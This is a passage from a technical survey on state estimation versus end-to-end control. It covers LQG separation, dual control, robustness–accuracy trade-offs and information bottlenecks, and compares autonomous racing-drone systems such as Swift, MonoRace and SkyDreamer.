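The controller cannot change the second term. The filter receives every command and adds its full effect to the prediction, so a command moves the true state and the estimate by the same amount and leaves the error unchanged. The remaining problem is to control the estimate $\mu_t$, which is available to the controller exactly. The estimate follows the same linear dynamics as the state, with the innovations acting as random shocks, and for a quadratic cost the best gain does not depend on the size of the shocks.

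Suppose the delivery robot drifts sideways in a corridor by a random amount with a variance of 1 square decimetre at every step. A sensor measures its offset from the centre with an error variance of 2, and the cost is the squared offset plus twice the squared steering correction. With perfect sensing, the best controller corrects half the offset at each step, for an average cost of 2. With the noisy sensor and a Kalman filter, the average cost is 3. If the sensor's variance rises to 6, the filter's gain falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the average cost rises to 4, but the best controller still corrects half the estimated offset. No other policy using the same sensor can achieve a lower average cost, including a network trained end to end on the raw readings.

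The argument uses every assumption. Linearity keeps the estimation error independent of the commands, provided the filter has the right model. Gaussian noise lets the Kalman filter compute the mean of the belief. Because the cost is quadratic, estimation errors add a fixed amount to it without changing the best action, so the policy needs no margin for error. The braking car needed one because its cost jumps at the obstacle. The noise must also be independent over time, and the motors must be able to carry out any command, since a steering limit would make the best controller nonlinear.

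*The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) extends the principle from Gaussian noise to a broad class of other noise, although the estimator may then need a nonlinear filter to compute the mean. Some early proofs were incomplete even for Gaussian noise, because they overlooked that a nonlinear controller makes the system's signals non-Gaussian.

### Why the full belief is enough

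A weaker form of separation holds for every POMDP, however nonlinear. Let $V(b)$ be the highest expected reward that an agent with belief $b$ can still collect. In a task without a time limit, it satisfies

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid b,a)\,V(b')\Big]$$

where $b'$ is the belief after action $a$ and measurement $o'$. The belief determines the expected immediate reward and the probability of each measurement, and Bayes' rule computes $b'$ from $b$, $a$ and $o'$ alone. Two robots with different pasts but the same belief therefore have the same prospects, and neither could do better by looking up its old sensor data. An estimator that computes the belief and a policy that maps beliefs to actions can together be optimal.

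*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) describes LQG control as a special case of a POMDP. The belief in LQG is Gaussian, and the designer can compute its covariance schedule in advance, so the estimator only needs to send the controller the mean.

So separating estimation from control need not reduce performance, but a modular system can still perform worse if its estimator passes the controller less than the full belief. In the two-lane example, the vehicle's mean position was on the lane line, and no policy could recover the two lanes from that mean.

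The model behind the belief may also be wrong. On the wet floor, the innovations kept pointing in the same direction, but the filter had no variable for slip, so its estimate did not include this evidence. A policy with the raw readings could in principle have learned to use the evidence, and this is the best theoretical argument for end-to-end policies.

Finally, the designer may have built the policy for a different message from the one it receives. Suppose the braking car's estimator always has a standard deviation of 4 metres but sends only the estimated gap. A policy designed for exact gaps drives at up to 15.5 m/s when the estimate is 20 metres. One designed for this estimator can subtract the safety margin itself and drive at 11.3 m/s, as if it had received the covariance. Both policies receive the same message, so the first policy's excess speed comes from its design.

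### Where acting on the best guess fails

The LQG controller uses certainty equivalence, meaning it treats the state estimate as the true state. *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2018) gives a small example of how this fails in a nonlinear system. A robot moves along a row of five squares, with the goal on square 3 and lava on square 5. Its belief assigns probabilities of 30% to square 1, 40% to square 2 and 30% to square 4. The best move from square 2, the most probable position, is one step right, but that step takes the robot into the lava if it is on square 4. The safe plan is to move left three times, which puts the robot on square 1 wherever it started, and then right twice.

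Certainty equivalence also ignores what the agent could learn from an action. Suppose the delivery robot is 3 decimetres off the centre of the corridor, and there is a 50% chance that a technician connected its steering the wrong way round. A command $u$ moves the robot by $bu$, where $b$ is either +1 or −1. The mean of $b$ is 0, so a controller that treats the mean as the true value calculates that steering has no effect. It sends no command, so the robot gets no information about $b$ and stays off centre indefinitely.

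A test command of 1 decimetre would leave the robot at 2 or 4 decimetres, which raises the expected squared offset from 9 to 10 for one step. With an accurate sensor, the robot can then determine the sign of $b$ and return to the centre. If the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 decimetre, the robot gets the sign wrong 16% of the time. A test command of 2 decimetres reduces this to about 2% but raises the expected squared offset to 13.

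Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control around 1960, because each command both steers the system and provides information about it. The conflict arises here because the unknown $b$ multiplies the command, which makes the system nonlinear. LQG problems avoid it because commands have no effect on the error covariance.

*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) points out that data from a nearly optimal controller can lack the information needed to improve it, even when its sensors measure the full state. Suppose the robot's offset follows $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t$ plus noise, and the robot always corrects half its offset, so $u_t = -0.5x_t$. The data then reveal only $a - 0.5b$. The values $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.6$ both give 0.5, so no amount of driving with this controller can distinguish them. But with the costs from the corridor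 example, the best gain is 0.5 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. Adding small random steering commands would solve the problem, because the command would no longer be a fixed multiple of the offset.

Exact planning over beliefs is rarely feasible, so designers add random test commands, plan a few steps ahead, or reward informative behaviour directly. For example, the racing drone Swift received a reward during training for keeping the next gate in view.

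### Optimal but fragile

Gain margin, one measure of robustness, is how much the strength of the motors' response can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable. In continuous time, a linear-quadratic controller that knows the full state remains stable as long as the response is more than half as strong as modelled, with no upper limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin is guaranteed when the controller relies on a Kalman filter's estimate of the state.

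The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. The sensor measures one of them and the command acts on the other. Let $q$ be the weight of state errors in the cost and $\sigma$ the strength of the process noise, and define $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. If the motor responds $m$ times as strongly as the model predicts, the system can be stable only if

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

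For $q = \sigma = 60$, both $d$ and $f$ are 10, and $m$ must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. A motor slightly more than 1% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, the width of this range shrinks towards zero. Doyle remarked that engineers had often raised the assumed process noise, or lowered the penalty on control effort, as an ad hoc way to make designs less sensitive. In this example, both changes make the design more sensitive.

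The estimator is only part of the cause of the fragility. Venkataraman and Seiler converted the example to discrete time and searched for a policy directly, without building a filter from the model. They adjusted four parameters by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy had a cost 8.3% higher than the LQG controller's and was almost as fragile.

| Controller | Stable range of motor response | Phase margin |
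|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter and optimal gain | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Policy found by direct search | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° |

The phase margin measures tolerance to delay, and a full-state controller in continuous time is guaranteed 60°. The search used exact expected rewards, so these figures show what a learner with unlimited data would find. Any method that optimises the same objective on the same model will approach the same fragile solution. Venkataraman and Seiler recovered some robustness by randomly perturbing the commands during training. Larger perturbations widened the margins but reduced performance further.

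Fragile problems also take more data to learn. Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on the extra cost of a controller learned from $N$ recorded runs:

$$\text{extra cost} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4N}\operatorname{tr}(H F^{-1})$$

$H$ measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller is designed for slightly wrong parameters, and $F$ (the Fisher information) measures how much one run reveals about the parameters. In a variant of Doyle's example, a single number $\sigma$ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on commands. As $\sigma$ shrinks, $H$ grows in proportion to $\sigma^{-3/2}$ while $F$ levels off. If $\sigma$ is 100 times smaller, learning therefore takes 1,000 times as much data to keep the extra cost the same, even though the best achievable cost barely changes. A more precise sensor makes this problem harder to learn because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive.

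The bound applies to every algorithm that turns recorded data into a linear controller, including those that give the policy a stack of past measurements. It is a worst case over systems close to the true one, and it holds only when $N$ is large. In that regime, estimating the model and then treating it as exact comes within a factor of two of the bound, so leaving out the explicit model would gain little. The result assumes the model has the right form. In a similar example where the designer fixes one motor parameter at a value that is wrong by $\varepsilon$, the extra cost is proportional to $\varepsilon^2 H$, and more data will not remove it.

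### Trading accuracy for robustness

Doyle suggested restoring some margin by designing the filter for noise that the system does not have. This makes the filter less accurate when the model is right, and the same trade-off appears in a single correction step.

In the earlier example, a laser with variance 1 m² corrects a prediction with variance 4 m². With gain $K$, the error variance after the correction is $4(1-K)^2 + K^2$, which is lowest at $K = 0.8$. A sensor reading that is wrong by 5 metres moves the estimate by $5K$ metres.

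| Gain | Error variance, sensor as specified | Error variance, sensor variance really 4 m² | Bias from a 5 m false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 m² | 2.7 m² | 4 m |
| 0.6 | 1.0 m² | 2.1 m² | 3 m |
| 0.4 | 1.6 m² | 2.1 m² | 2 m |
| 0.2 | 2.6 m² | 2.7 m² | 1 m |

Halving the gain from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the ordinary error variance but also halves the bias. The lower gain has a smaller mean squared error if more than about one reading in 15 is false by 5 metres. Small reductions in gain add little error variance because the variance is almost flat near its minimum. A gain of 0.7 raises the variance by only 6% and reduces the bias to 3.5 metres.

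Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for linear filters with constant gain, assuming a stable linear system and independent Gaussian noise. They measured accuracy by the total steady-state error variance, and sensitivity by how fast this variance rises when the sensor noise is larger than expected. The lowest achievable sensitivity strictly falls as the designer accepts a larger error. The trade-off curve runs from the Kalman filter, which has the smallest error and the highest sensitivity, to a filter that ignores its sensors and has zero sensitivity.

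They also derived the best filter for each point on the curve. Rearranging their formula shows that this filter is a Kalman filter designed for a noisier sensor. To protect against an increase of up to $\gamma$ in the total sensor variance, the designer replaces the noise covariance $R$ with $R + \gamma I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This result assumes that $\gamma$ is small. In the example above, a Kalman filter would use a gain of 0.4 if the sensor variance were 6 m² instead of 1 m².

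In a simulation of a vehicle that tracked a path by camera, the Kalman filter did better under the expected noise, and the robust filter did better when the noise was much larger. The trade-off also appeared with non-Gaussian perception errors taken from clear and rainy weather in a driving simulator. The theorem establishes that a trade-off exists but not how severe it is, and it covers only linear filters. A gate is nonlinear and can do better against large errors. With a gain of 0.8, a 95% gate would reject about 60% of readings that are wrong by 5 metres, though it would also discard a few correct ones.

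### The role of observability

How severe the trade-off is depends largely on how well the sensors determine the state. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, studied an attacker who sees the actual noise and adds the most damaging false data of total size up to $\varepsilon$. The estimator multiplies the list of all measurements $y$ by a fixed matrix $G$. The attack's effect on the mean squared error then lies between two bounds:

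$$2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert G^\top(x-Gy)\rVert + \varepsilon^2\lambda_{\min} \;\le\; \text{extra error} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\lVert G^\top(x-Gy)\rVert + \varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $G^\top G$. The bounds differ only in the $\varepsilon^2$ term, so they nearly agree for small attacks. When only one quantity is estimated, the upper bound is exact. In the example with a prediction variance of 4 m², an attack of up to 1 metre adds 1.8 m² at a gain of 0.8 and 1.0 m² at a gain of 0.4. The total error is about 2.6 m² in both cases, so halving the gain helps only against stronger attacks.

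Large entries in $G$ make an estimator vulnerable, and poor observability forces the designer to use them. Suppose a robot calculates its speed from two position readings. A false shift of 5 cm in one reading changes the speed estimate by 0.05 m/s if the readings are a second apart, and by 0.5 m/s if they are a tenth of a second apart. Speed has little effect on the readings over the shorter interval, so the estimator has to amplify small differences between them, including false ones.

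The rank test for observability gives only a yes or no. The observability gramian measures the degree:

$$W_o = \sum_{t=0}^{N} (A^t)^\top C^\top C A^t$$

Without noise, a starting state $x$ would produce measurements with a total squared size of $x^\top W_o x$, where $W_o$ is the gramian. A small eigenvalue of $W_o$ therefore means that some direction of the state hardly affects the sensors. Zhang and colleagues proved lower and upper bounds on the damage an attacker can do to a Kalman filter. The lower bound rises as the gramian shrinks overall, and the upper bound falls as the gramian's smallest eigenvalue grows. The simplest versions of these results assume equally strong noise in every direction and a state that only rotates and shrinks between steps.

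Another experiment tested whether a nonlinear estimator could escape the trade-off. A small neural network did about as well as the best linear estimators in one two-variable system. Its performance under attack may have been worse than measured, because the search for the most damaging false data was only approximate.

These results favour better sensing over more cautious filtering. If the robot in the gain example adds a second, independent sensor with variance 1 m², the optimal gains fall to 0.44 each and the error variance drops from 0.8 to 0.44 m². A 5-metre error in one sensor then moves the estimate by 2.2 metres instead of 4. That is almost as much protection as halving the gain gave, with better accuracy in normal conditions. An end-to-end policy could also benefit from the second sensor.

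### When discarding information helps

A policy cannot gain by receiving less of a correct belief, but Pacelli and Majumdar argue that real robots often benefit from using less information because their models are wrong. They give the example of people catching a ball, who run so that the ball stays at a constant angle in their view. This works without estimating the ball's speed or the wind to calculate where it will land.

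Their method searches for such shortcuts automatically. It places a small set of task-relevant variables $\tilde x_t$ between the state and the action, and minimises

$$\sum_t \Big(\mathbb{E}[c_t] + \frac{1}{\beta}\, I(x_t;\tilde x_t)\Big)$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at time $t$. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the variables reveal about the state, and a smaller $\beta$ forces the policy to use less information. This is called an information bottleneck.

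Pacelli and Majumdar also proved a bound on the cost when the robot has to estimate these variables from imperfect sensors. The bound holds if the joint distribution of states, variables and actions stays close to the one in the design, with a divergence of at most $I/\beta$ at each step. The total expected cost is then at most

$$\sum_t \Big(\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{c_t}\big] + \frac{1}{\beta}\, I(x_t;\tilde x_t)\Big)$$

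The logarithmic term gives bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does. The permitted divergence shrinks as the policy uses less information, so the theorem does not show that a tighter bottleneck tolerates larger changes. But sensor errors also have less influence on such a policy's actions.

*Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) tests a reinforcement learning version of the method on a continuous form of the lava problem. The robot starts somewhere on a 5-metre line between a wall and the lava, and has to stop 3 metres from the wall. The table shows average costs for this policy and for one with the same network structure that minimised only the expected cost. Both were trained with almost perfect sensors.

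| Variance of sensor noise | Standard policy | Bottleneck policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (as in training) | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| 0.01 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.1 | 66.3 | 36.2 |
| 1 | 172.4 | 37.4 |

The standard policy drives straight to the target. The bottleneck policy first drives left until it hits the wall and then moves right by a fixed distance, so it hardly needs its sensors. It performs 17% worse in training conditions, but noise has almost no effect on it. This is consistent with the belief being sufficient, because a planner that knew how noisy the sensors had become could choose the same detour. The bottleneck helped because neither policy had that information.

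In a simulated ball-catching task with a camera, the bottleneck policy missed the ball by 18 cm on average in training conditions, compared with 9 cm for the standard policy. With strong pixel noise, the bottleneck policy missed by 27 cm and the standard policy by 1.87 metres. The bottleneck policy also performed better with six of seven new backgrounds, all except a reddish one that resembled the brick wall from training. These comparisons probably overstate the method's advantage, because the standard policy was trained without noisy images or varied backgrounds, and adding them is a common and simple remedy.

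The limits are clearer in a third task, in which a robot arm guided by a depth camera had to pick up a mug. When the mug appeared at angles outside the training range, the failure rate rose from 11% to 18% for the standard policy and from 9% to 13% for the bottleneck policy. When it appeared at positions outside the training range, the standard policy failed in 37% of trials and the bottleneck policy in 36%. The mug's angle matters little for the grasp, but no policy can discard the mug's position and still grasp it reliably.

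Discarding information therefore helps when it is irrelevant to the task, or when the robot can do without it as it did at the wall, and when its quality or content changes in ways the designer did not model. The robot can still use an estimator. In the 2018 experiments, a simulated hopping robot used a Kalman filter to track a single task-relevant number. It performed more reliably than a controller with a full state estimate when both had the wrong sensor model, but the full estimate worked better when the model was right.

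An ordinary state estimate is also a bottleneck, but engineers design it by hand. A list of object positions harmlessly omits the colour of a brick wall, but it also omits that one of the objects is a school bus, which should make a driver slow down. Leaving out the wall's colour protects only the policy, because the network that finds the objects still receives the whole image, and an unfamiliar background can cause errors in its detections before the estimate is produced.

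## Racing drones with and without an explicit estimator

The theory shows that a policy can perform worse when it is given only a state estimate, but not how much worse a real robot would perform. Drone racing offers some evidence, because research groups have built very fast drones with and without an explicit estimator. Performance is easy to measure as the time a drone takes to fly through a set sequence of gates. The drone has little time to correct mistakes, since at 20 metres per second a position estimate that is 50 milliseconds out of date is wrong by a metre. Sharp turns also blur the camera images, and vibration disturbs the inertial sensor.

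The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held its first drone championship in April 2025. Its teams are easier to compare because they all received the same drone, with one forward-facing camera and a low-cost inertial sensor (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*).

Racing favours explicit estimators in one respect. The gates have a known size and known positions, so a few numbers describe almost everything that matters for the next command, which is not true for a car driving past a school.

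### Swift

Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe a modular system with four parts:

1. A visual-inertial estimator tracks features in the camera images and combines them with inertial readings. Its position estimate drifts substantially in fast flight.
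2. A neural network finds the corners of the gates, and a geometric calculation uses a map of the track to work out where the drone must be.
3. A Kalman filter compares the two positions, estimates the drift and subtracts it. To set the measurement noise, the software repeats the geometric calculation with 20 slightly shifted sets of corners and measures the spread.
4. A policy with two layers of 128 neurons receives 31 numbers: the drone's estimated state, the relative positions of the next gate's corners, and the previous command. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates.

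The policy receives no margin of error with its state estimates, but it was trained on errors like those the estimator makes in flight. Kaufmann and colleagues first trained it in simulation on exact states. They then flew it on the real track while a motion-capture system measured the drone's true state and the onboard estimator ran alongside. About 50 seconds of flight gave them enough data to model the estimator's errors in position, velocity and orientation. The modeled errors depend on the drone's state and persist from one moment to the next, as real drift does. The researchers added these errors to the simulated states and trained the policy further.

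Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time by half a second. It lost ten races, four because it hit the opponent, four because it hit a gate and two because it was slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested in simulation how much Swift's training on realistic errors mattered. They compared Swift with three alternatives: a policy trained only on exact states and simple dynamics, a policy trained with generic random variation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. With exact states and simple dynamics, all four finished, and the conventional controller was fastest. With realistic estimation errors, Swift still finished, with slightly slower lap times, but none of the alternatives completed a lap.

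This comparison favours Swift because the test used the same error model as Swift's training. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore gave the alternatives access to that model too. The alternatives' completion rates rose, but only Swift reliably finished the track. A good estimator and a good policy can evidently fail together if the policy has not been prepared for the estimator's errors.

Changing the policy can also change the errors, since the drone then sees the gates from different positions. The effect was small in this case. A second round of measurement and training changed the lap time by 0.02 seconds and the distance from the gate centres by 9 cm.

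The method needed motion capture on the race track itself, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes the track's appearance.

### MonoRace

The 2025 championship in Abu Dhabi had no motion-capture system, so teams could not measure their estimators' errors as Swift's designers had. MAVLab, a team from Delft University of Technology, won three of the four events, according to A2RL's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*. One of these was a knockout tournament against human pilots, although neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final. The winning system reached 28.2 m/s with a single camera. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe how it works:

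1. The current state estimate predicts where the nearest gates should appear, and the software crops that part of the image.
2. A network called GateNet marks the pixels that belong to a gate.
3. An algorithm fits lines to the gate's edges, takes their intersections as corners and matches these to the predicted corners. RANSAC removes the mismatches.
4. A geometric calculation turns the matched corners into a position.
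5. An extended Kalman filter fuses this position with the inertial readings. It also corrects for the camera's delay, which in simulation reduced the position error from 28.9 to 10.3 cm.
6. A policy with three layers of 64 neurons receives 24 numbers and sends commands directly to the four motors, 500 times a second.

The state estimate influences perception in the first and third steps, so a badly wrong estimate can make the system crop the wrong part of the image or reject correct corners. The matching is fairly tolerant and accepts corners up to 100 pixels from their predicted positions.

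The filter calculates the variance of each camera position from a simple rule:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{0.02\,d^2}{N_c^2\,N_g}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the gate in metres, $N_c$ the number of corners and $N_g$ the number of gates. One gate at 10 metres with four corners gives a variance of 0.02 × 100 / 16 = 0.125 m², or a standard deviation of 35 cm. At 5 metres the standard deviation is 18 cm. With eight corners on two gates at 10 metres, the variance falls to 0.016 m², an eighth of the first value. If the corner errors were independent, doubling the number of corners would only halve the variance. Gates at different distances add information because they help separate a change in position from a rotation, but the rule is still a rough approximation.

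The filter accepts a camera position if

$$\lVert \text{difference from the estimate} \rVert^2 < 16\,N_c^2\,\operatorname{tr}(P)$$

where $P$ is the covariance of the estimated position. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction, four corners give a limit of 2.8 metres. A standard 95% gate would allow about 1 metre with the variance calculated above. The wide limit lets in more bad positions, but it also makes it less likely that a wrong estimate causes the filter to reject correct ones, as happened to the robot on the wet floor.

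MonoRace's policy trained on simulated states with no estimation errors. Its robustness comes from other parts of the training. For most versions of the policy, training varied most of the drone's physical parameters by 40 to 50%. The simulated drone also had to pass within 20 to 28 cm of each gate's centre, while the real openings extend 75 cm from the centre. This leaves over 30 cm for estimation errors, even after allowing for the drone's width.

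The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, which Bahnam and colleagues attribute to its lack of vision errors. The slowest policy completed 38 of 43 real flights, and the much faster one that won the time trial completed 5 of 7.

An explicit estimate also helped the team recalibrate the camera, whose flexible mount shifted after crashes. A two-degree shift moves a gate's apparent position by 35 cm at 10 metres. After a repair, the team flew a lap with a slow policy. Software then searched for the camera angles that best matched the gate outlines predicted from the state estimate to the observed ones. It recovered the angles to within about one degree. Azhari and colleagues caution that MAVLab judged accuracy partly by whether the filter agreed with its own camera-based positions, which can hide errors common to both.

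### Corrupted images and a saturated accelerometer

MonoRace had two sensor faults during the competition. The camera cable bent in hard turns and touched other electronics, and the interference produced coloured bars, shifted sections and outdated pixels in the images. Over ten recorded flights, this corrupted 8% to 75% of the images. One drone completed two laps with half its images corrupted.

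Two of the ten flights ended in crashes. In one, the camera failed completely. In the other, 75% of the images were corrupted, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. Bahnam and colleagues credit the success of the other eight flights to three layers of protection: GateNet did not find gates in the corrupted areas, RANSAC removed false corners, and the filter rejected implausible positions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by flying with any of the layers switched off. Eight successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

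The second fault affected the accelerometer, which could measure up to 16 g. Hard manoeuvres and vibration exceeded this limit, making the readings erratic and quickly ruining the estimate. The team added a check that compares the measured acceleration with a prediction from a model of the drone. If the smoothed values differ by more than 22 m/s², the filter uses the prediction and raises its uncertainty, which gives the camera more weight.

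The policy that won the time trial completed two of four flights before this change and all three after it. Saturation caused both crashes. The improvement could easily be luck. With five successes in seven flights, all three later flights would succeed 29% of the time even if the change had no effect.

The recordings provide better evidence because replaying a fault tests the estimator directly and removes the luck of whether a drone just misses a gate. When Bahnam and colleagues replayed a flight that had crashed, the original filter's trajectory diverged from the true one, while the corrected filter showed the drone heading for the gate that it hit.

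### SkyDreamer

MAVLab also built SkyDreamer, which learns estimation and control together. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SkyDreamer* as an end-to-end policy, but its input is a mask of 64 by 64 pixels that shows only which pixels belong to a gate. GateNet, which is trained separately, produces this mask from each image, so part of perception remains a separate module.

An encoder compresses the mask, the measured rotation rates, the motor speeds and a list of the upcoming gates. A recurrent network combines this information with its hidden state, a set of learned numbers that carries information from earlier steps. The policy uses the result to choose the motor commands. A decoder uses the same numbers to estimate the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the angles of its camera mount, and physical properties such as its maximum motor speed. In training, the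 simulator supplies the true values, and the decoder's errors help shape the hidden state.

Like Swift, SkyDreamer trained on realistic errors, in this case errors in its masks. A second network, trained on about 4,000 simulated and real masks, made the clean simulated ones look like GateNet's imperfect output. SkyDreamer then flew 25 laps past dark gates that GateNet often outlined badly. However, the team had to cover one object in the hall that GateNet kept misidentifying as a gate.

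SkyDreamer flew 75 laps on small tracks in 15 flights without a crash, at accelerations of up to 6 g. Fifteen flights without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of up to about 18% per flight. On a larger track, it completed five of six flights and reached an estimated 21 m/s. The one crash involved a drone whose camera angles were outside the training range.

### Whether the decoded state drives the drone

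SkyDreamer's decoded state directly controls one decision, which is when to move on to the next gate. The software does this when the decoded position passes the current gate. In one flight the decoded position never quite crossed the threshold for passing the gate, so the software did not move on and the flight had to end. Verraest and colleagues moved the threshold by 15 cm and left this flight out of their success rate.

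For all other decisions, the decoded state only describes what the drone is doing. The policy does not receive it, although both depend on the same hidden state. One flight suggests the decoded state and the policy are closely linked. As the battery ran down, the maximum motor speed fell by about 30%, to below the range used in training. The decoded value tracked this drop, and the drone changed its path and finished all five laps.

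Other evidence suggests a looser link between decoding accuracy and flight performance. In some training runs, the decoded physical properties were less accurate or drifted considerably, but the drone flew almost as well. Either the policy did not need those properties, or the hidden state contained better information than the decoder extracted.

For safety monitoring, an engineer who logs the state estimate in Swift or MonoRace has the actual input to the policy. In SkyDreamer, the policy may not rely on the logged estimate, so it could fly well when the estimate is wrong or respond to something else when the estimate looks right. An engineer could test this by altering the hidden state until the decoded position moves by half a metre, then checking whether the motor commands change as they would for a drone that was really half a metre away.

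### Flying from full images

In *Dream to Fly*, Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on full colour images, with no state estimate or gate mask. In simulation, the policy learned to turn the camera towards the gates, although no term in the reward encouraged this. When Romero and colleagues added two gates beside the track that the drone did not have to pass, it turned the camera towards those too. The policy had apparently learned to collect information about the drone's position, which is the second purpose of a command in dual control.

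The policy controlled a real drone at up to 9 m/s, but the images came from a simulator. According to Verraest and colleagues, such tests measure the real drone's pose with motion capture, then render what its camera would see. The experiment shows that the policy can handle real flight dynamics, but gives little evidence of how it would cope with blur, glare or other faults in real images. Training took about 240 hours, compared with 50 minutes for the first stage of Swift's policy.

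### The championships of 2025 and 2026

The other leading teams in 2025 with published designs also used explicit estimators. Azhari and colleagues, from the South Korean university KAIST, came third in the time trial using a Kalman filter to correct a visual-inertial estimate with gate detections. A Czech team that reached the final four used a similar design. Novák, Petrlík and colleagues (2026) defend it on safety grounds in *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems*, arguing that learned racing policies often fit one track too closely, while their conventional controller has formal stability guarantees. Those guarantees don't cover the estimator, so the drone can still hit a gate if its state estimate is wrong.

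KAIST's drone reached 12 m/s in the time trial and just over 16 m/s in the drag race, while MonoRace reached a top speed of 28 m/s on the same hardware. The two systems differed this much in speed even though both had an explicit estimator.

In January 2026, a human pilot narrowly beat an autonomous drone at the A2RL Drone Championship. DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) reports that TII Racing, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, flew the fastest autonomous lap in 12.03 seconds, with MAVLab second at 12.83. TII Racing's drone then raced the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim in a best-of-nine final. They had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and could not recover.

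In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), TII researcher Aaesha Al Shehhi named the ability to recover as the main difference between human and AI pilots. She said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera, and that disturbances from a nearby drone can affect the sensors and cause a loss of control. An explicit estimator would not necessarily help with either problem. Unfamiliar lighting, for example, can cause the gate detector to fail before the filter receives any measurement.

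KAIST again used an explicit filter in 2026. Its system, ADR-VINS, corrects its state estimate using individual gate corners. Its drone reached 20.9 m/s, compared with 12 m/s in the 2025 time trial. The race reports give no details of the software used by the two fastest teams, TII and MAVLab. TII's most recent published system is modular. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone et al., 2025) describes a drone that used a second filter to smooth its state estimate enough for a conventional controller, and planned its path as if its motors were only about half as powerful as they were. That drone had a stereo camera, which the 2026 rules did not allow, so TII must have changed at least part of the design. MAVLab had both MonoRace and SkyDreamer to build on.

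Competitions may also favour modular designs for practical reasons. Azhari and colleagues chose a modular design partly because learned methods are hard to deploy in a short preparation period. A team that can label some images, adjust a filter and fly again the same afternoon has an advantage even if its design is no more robust.

### Comparing the designs

| | Swift | MonoRace | SkyDreamer | Dream to Fly |
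|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's main input | State estimate | State estimate | Learned hidden state | Learned hidden state |
| Source of images in flight | Real camera | Real camera | Real camera, reduced to a mask | Simulator |
| Errors included in training | Measured estimation errors | Varied dynamics, no estimation errors | Realistic mask errors, varied dynamics | None described |
| Motion capture | For training | None | As a reference only | During flight |
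| Top speed | About 22 m/s | 28 m/s | 21 m/s, estimated | 9 m/s |

These systems do not provide a controlled comparison of the two designs. MonoRace and SkyDreamer come closest, because they come from the same laboratory and use the same type of drone and a similar gate detector. But they flew on different tracks, and SkyDreamer's flights did not include MonoRace's image interference. SkyDreamer also avoided accelerometer saturation by not using an accelerometer. It had to learn how the motors move the drone, which is the same information MonoRace's filter used when its accelerometer saturated.

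The fastest autonomous flight reported in these studies used an explicit estimator, and a policy without one flew at up to 6 g. The two designs overlap, however, because MonoRace and SkyDreamer both first reduced the camera image to a mask of the gates, which discarded other information before the policy could use it. MonoRace had no way to detect other drones and flew into one in the multi-drone race. Replacing its filter with SkyDreamer's hidden state would not have solved this problem, since the mask would still have left out the other drones.

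MAVLab could run a fairer test with what it already has. It would fly both systems on the same track with the same gate detector, corrupt the same share of images for each, and count crashes over several dozen flights. An easier first step would be to feed identical recordings to MonoRace's filter and SkyDreamer's network, then compare both position estimates with motion capture as the corruption increases.

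## Driving and manipulation under corrupted sensing

Researchers have rarely compared how the same driving or manipulation system performs with corrupted sensors when it has an explicit state estimate and when it doesn't. Most experiments change a single component instead, such as an image filter, a memory or a rule for ignoring bad sensors. Together, they still show fairly well where robustness comes from.

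### Early tests of intermediate representations

Between 2018 and 2020, three studies tested whether policies do better with intermediate representations, such as depth maps and object outlines, than with pixels alone. In 2018, Alexander Sax and colleagues trained simulated robots to navigate scanned buildings, using features from networks trained on standard vision tasks. These robots needed less training than ones that learned from pixels, and they did better in buildings they had never seen. Which features worked best depended on the task.

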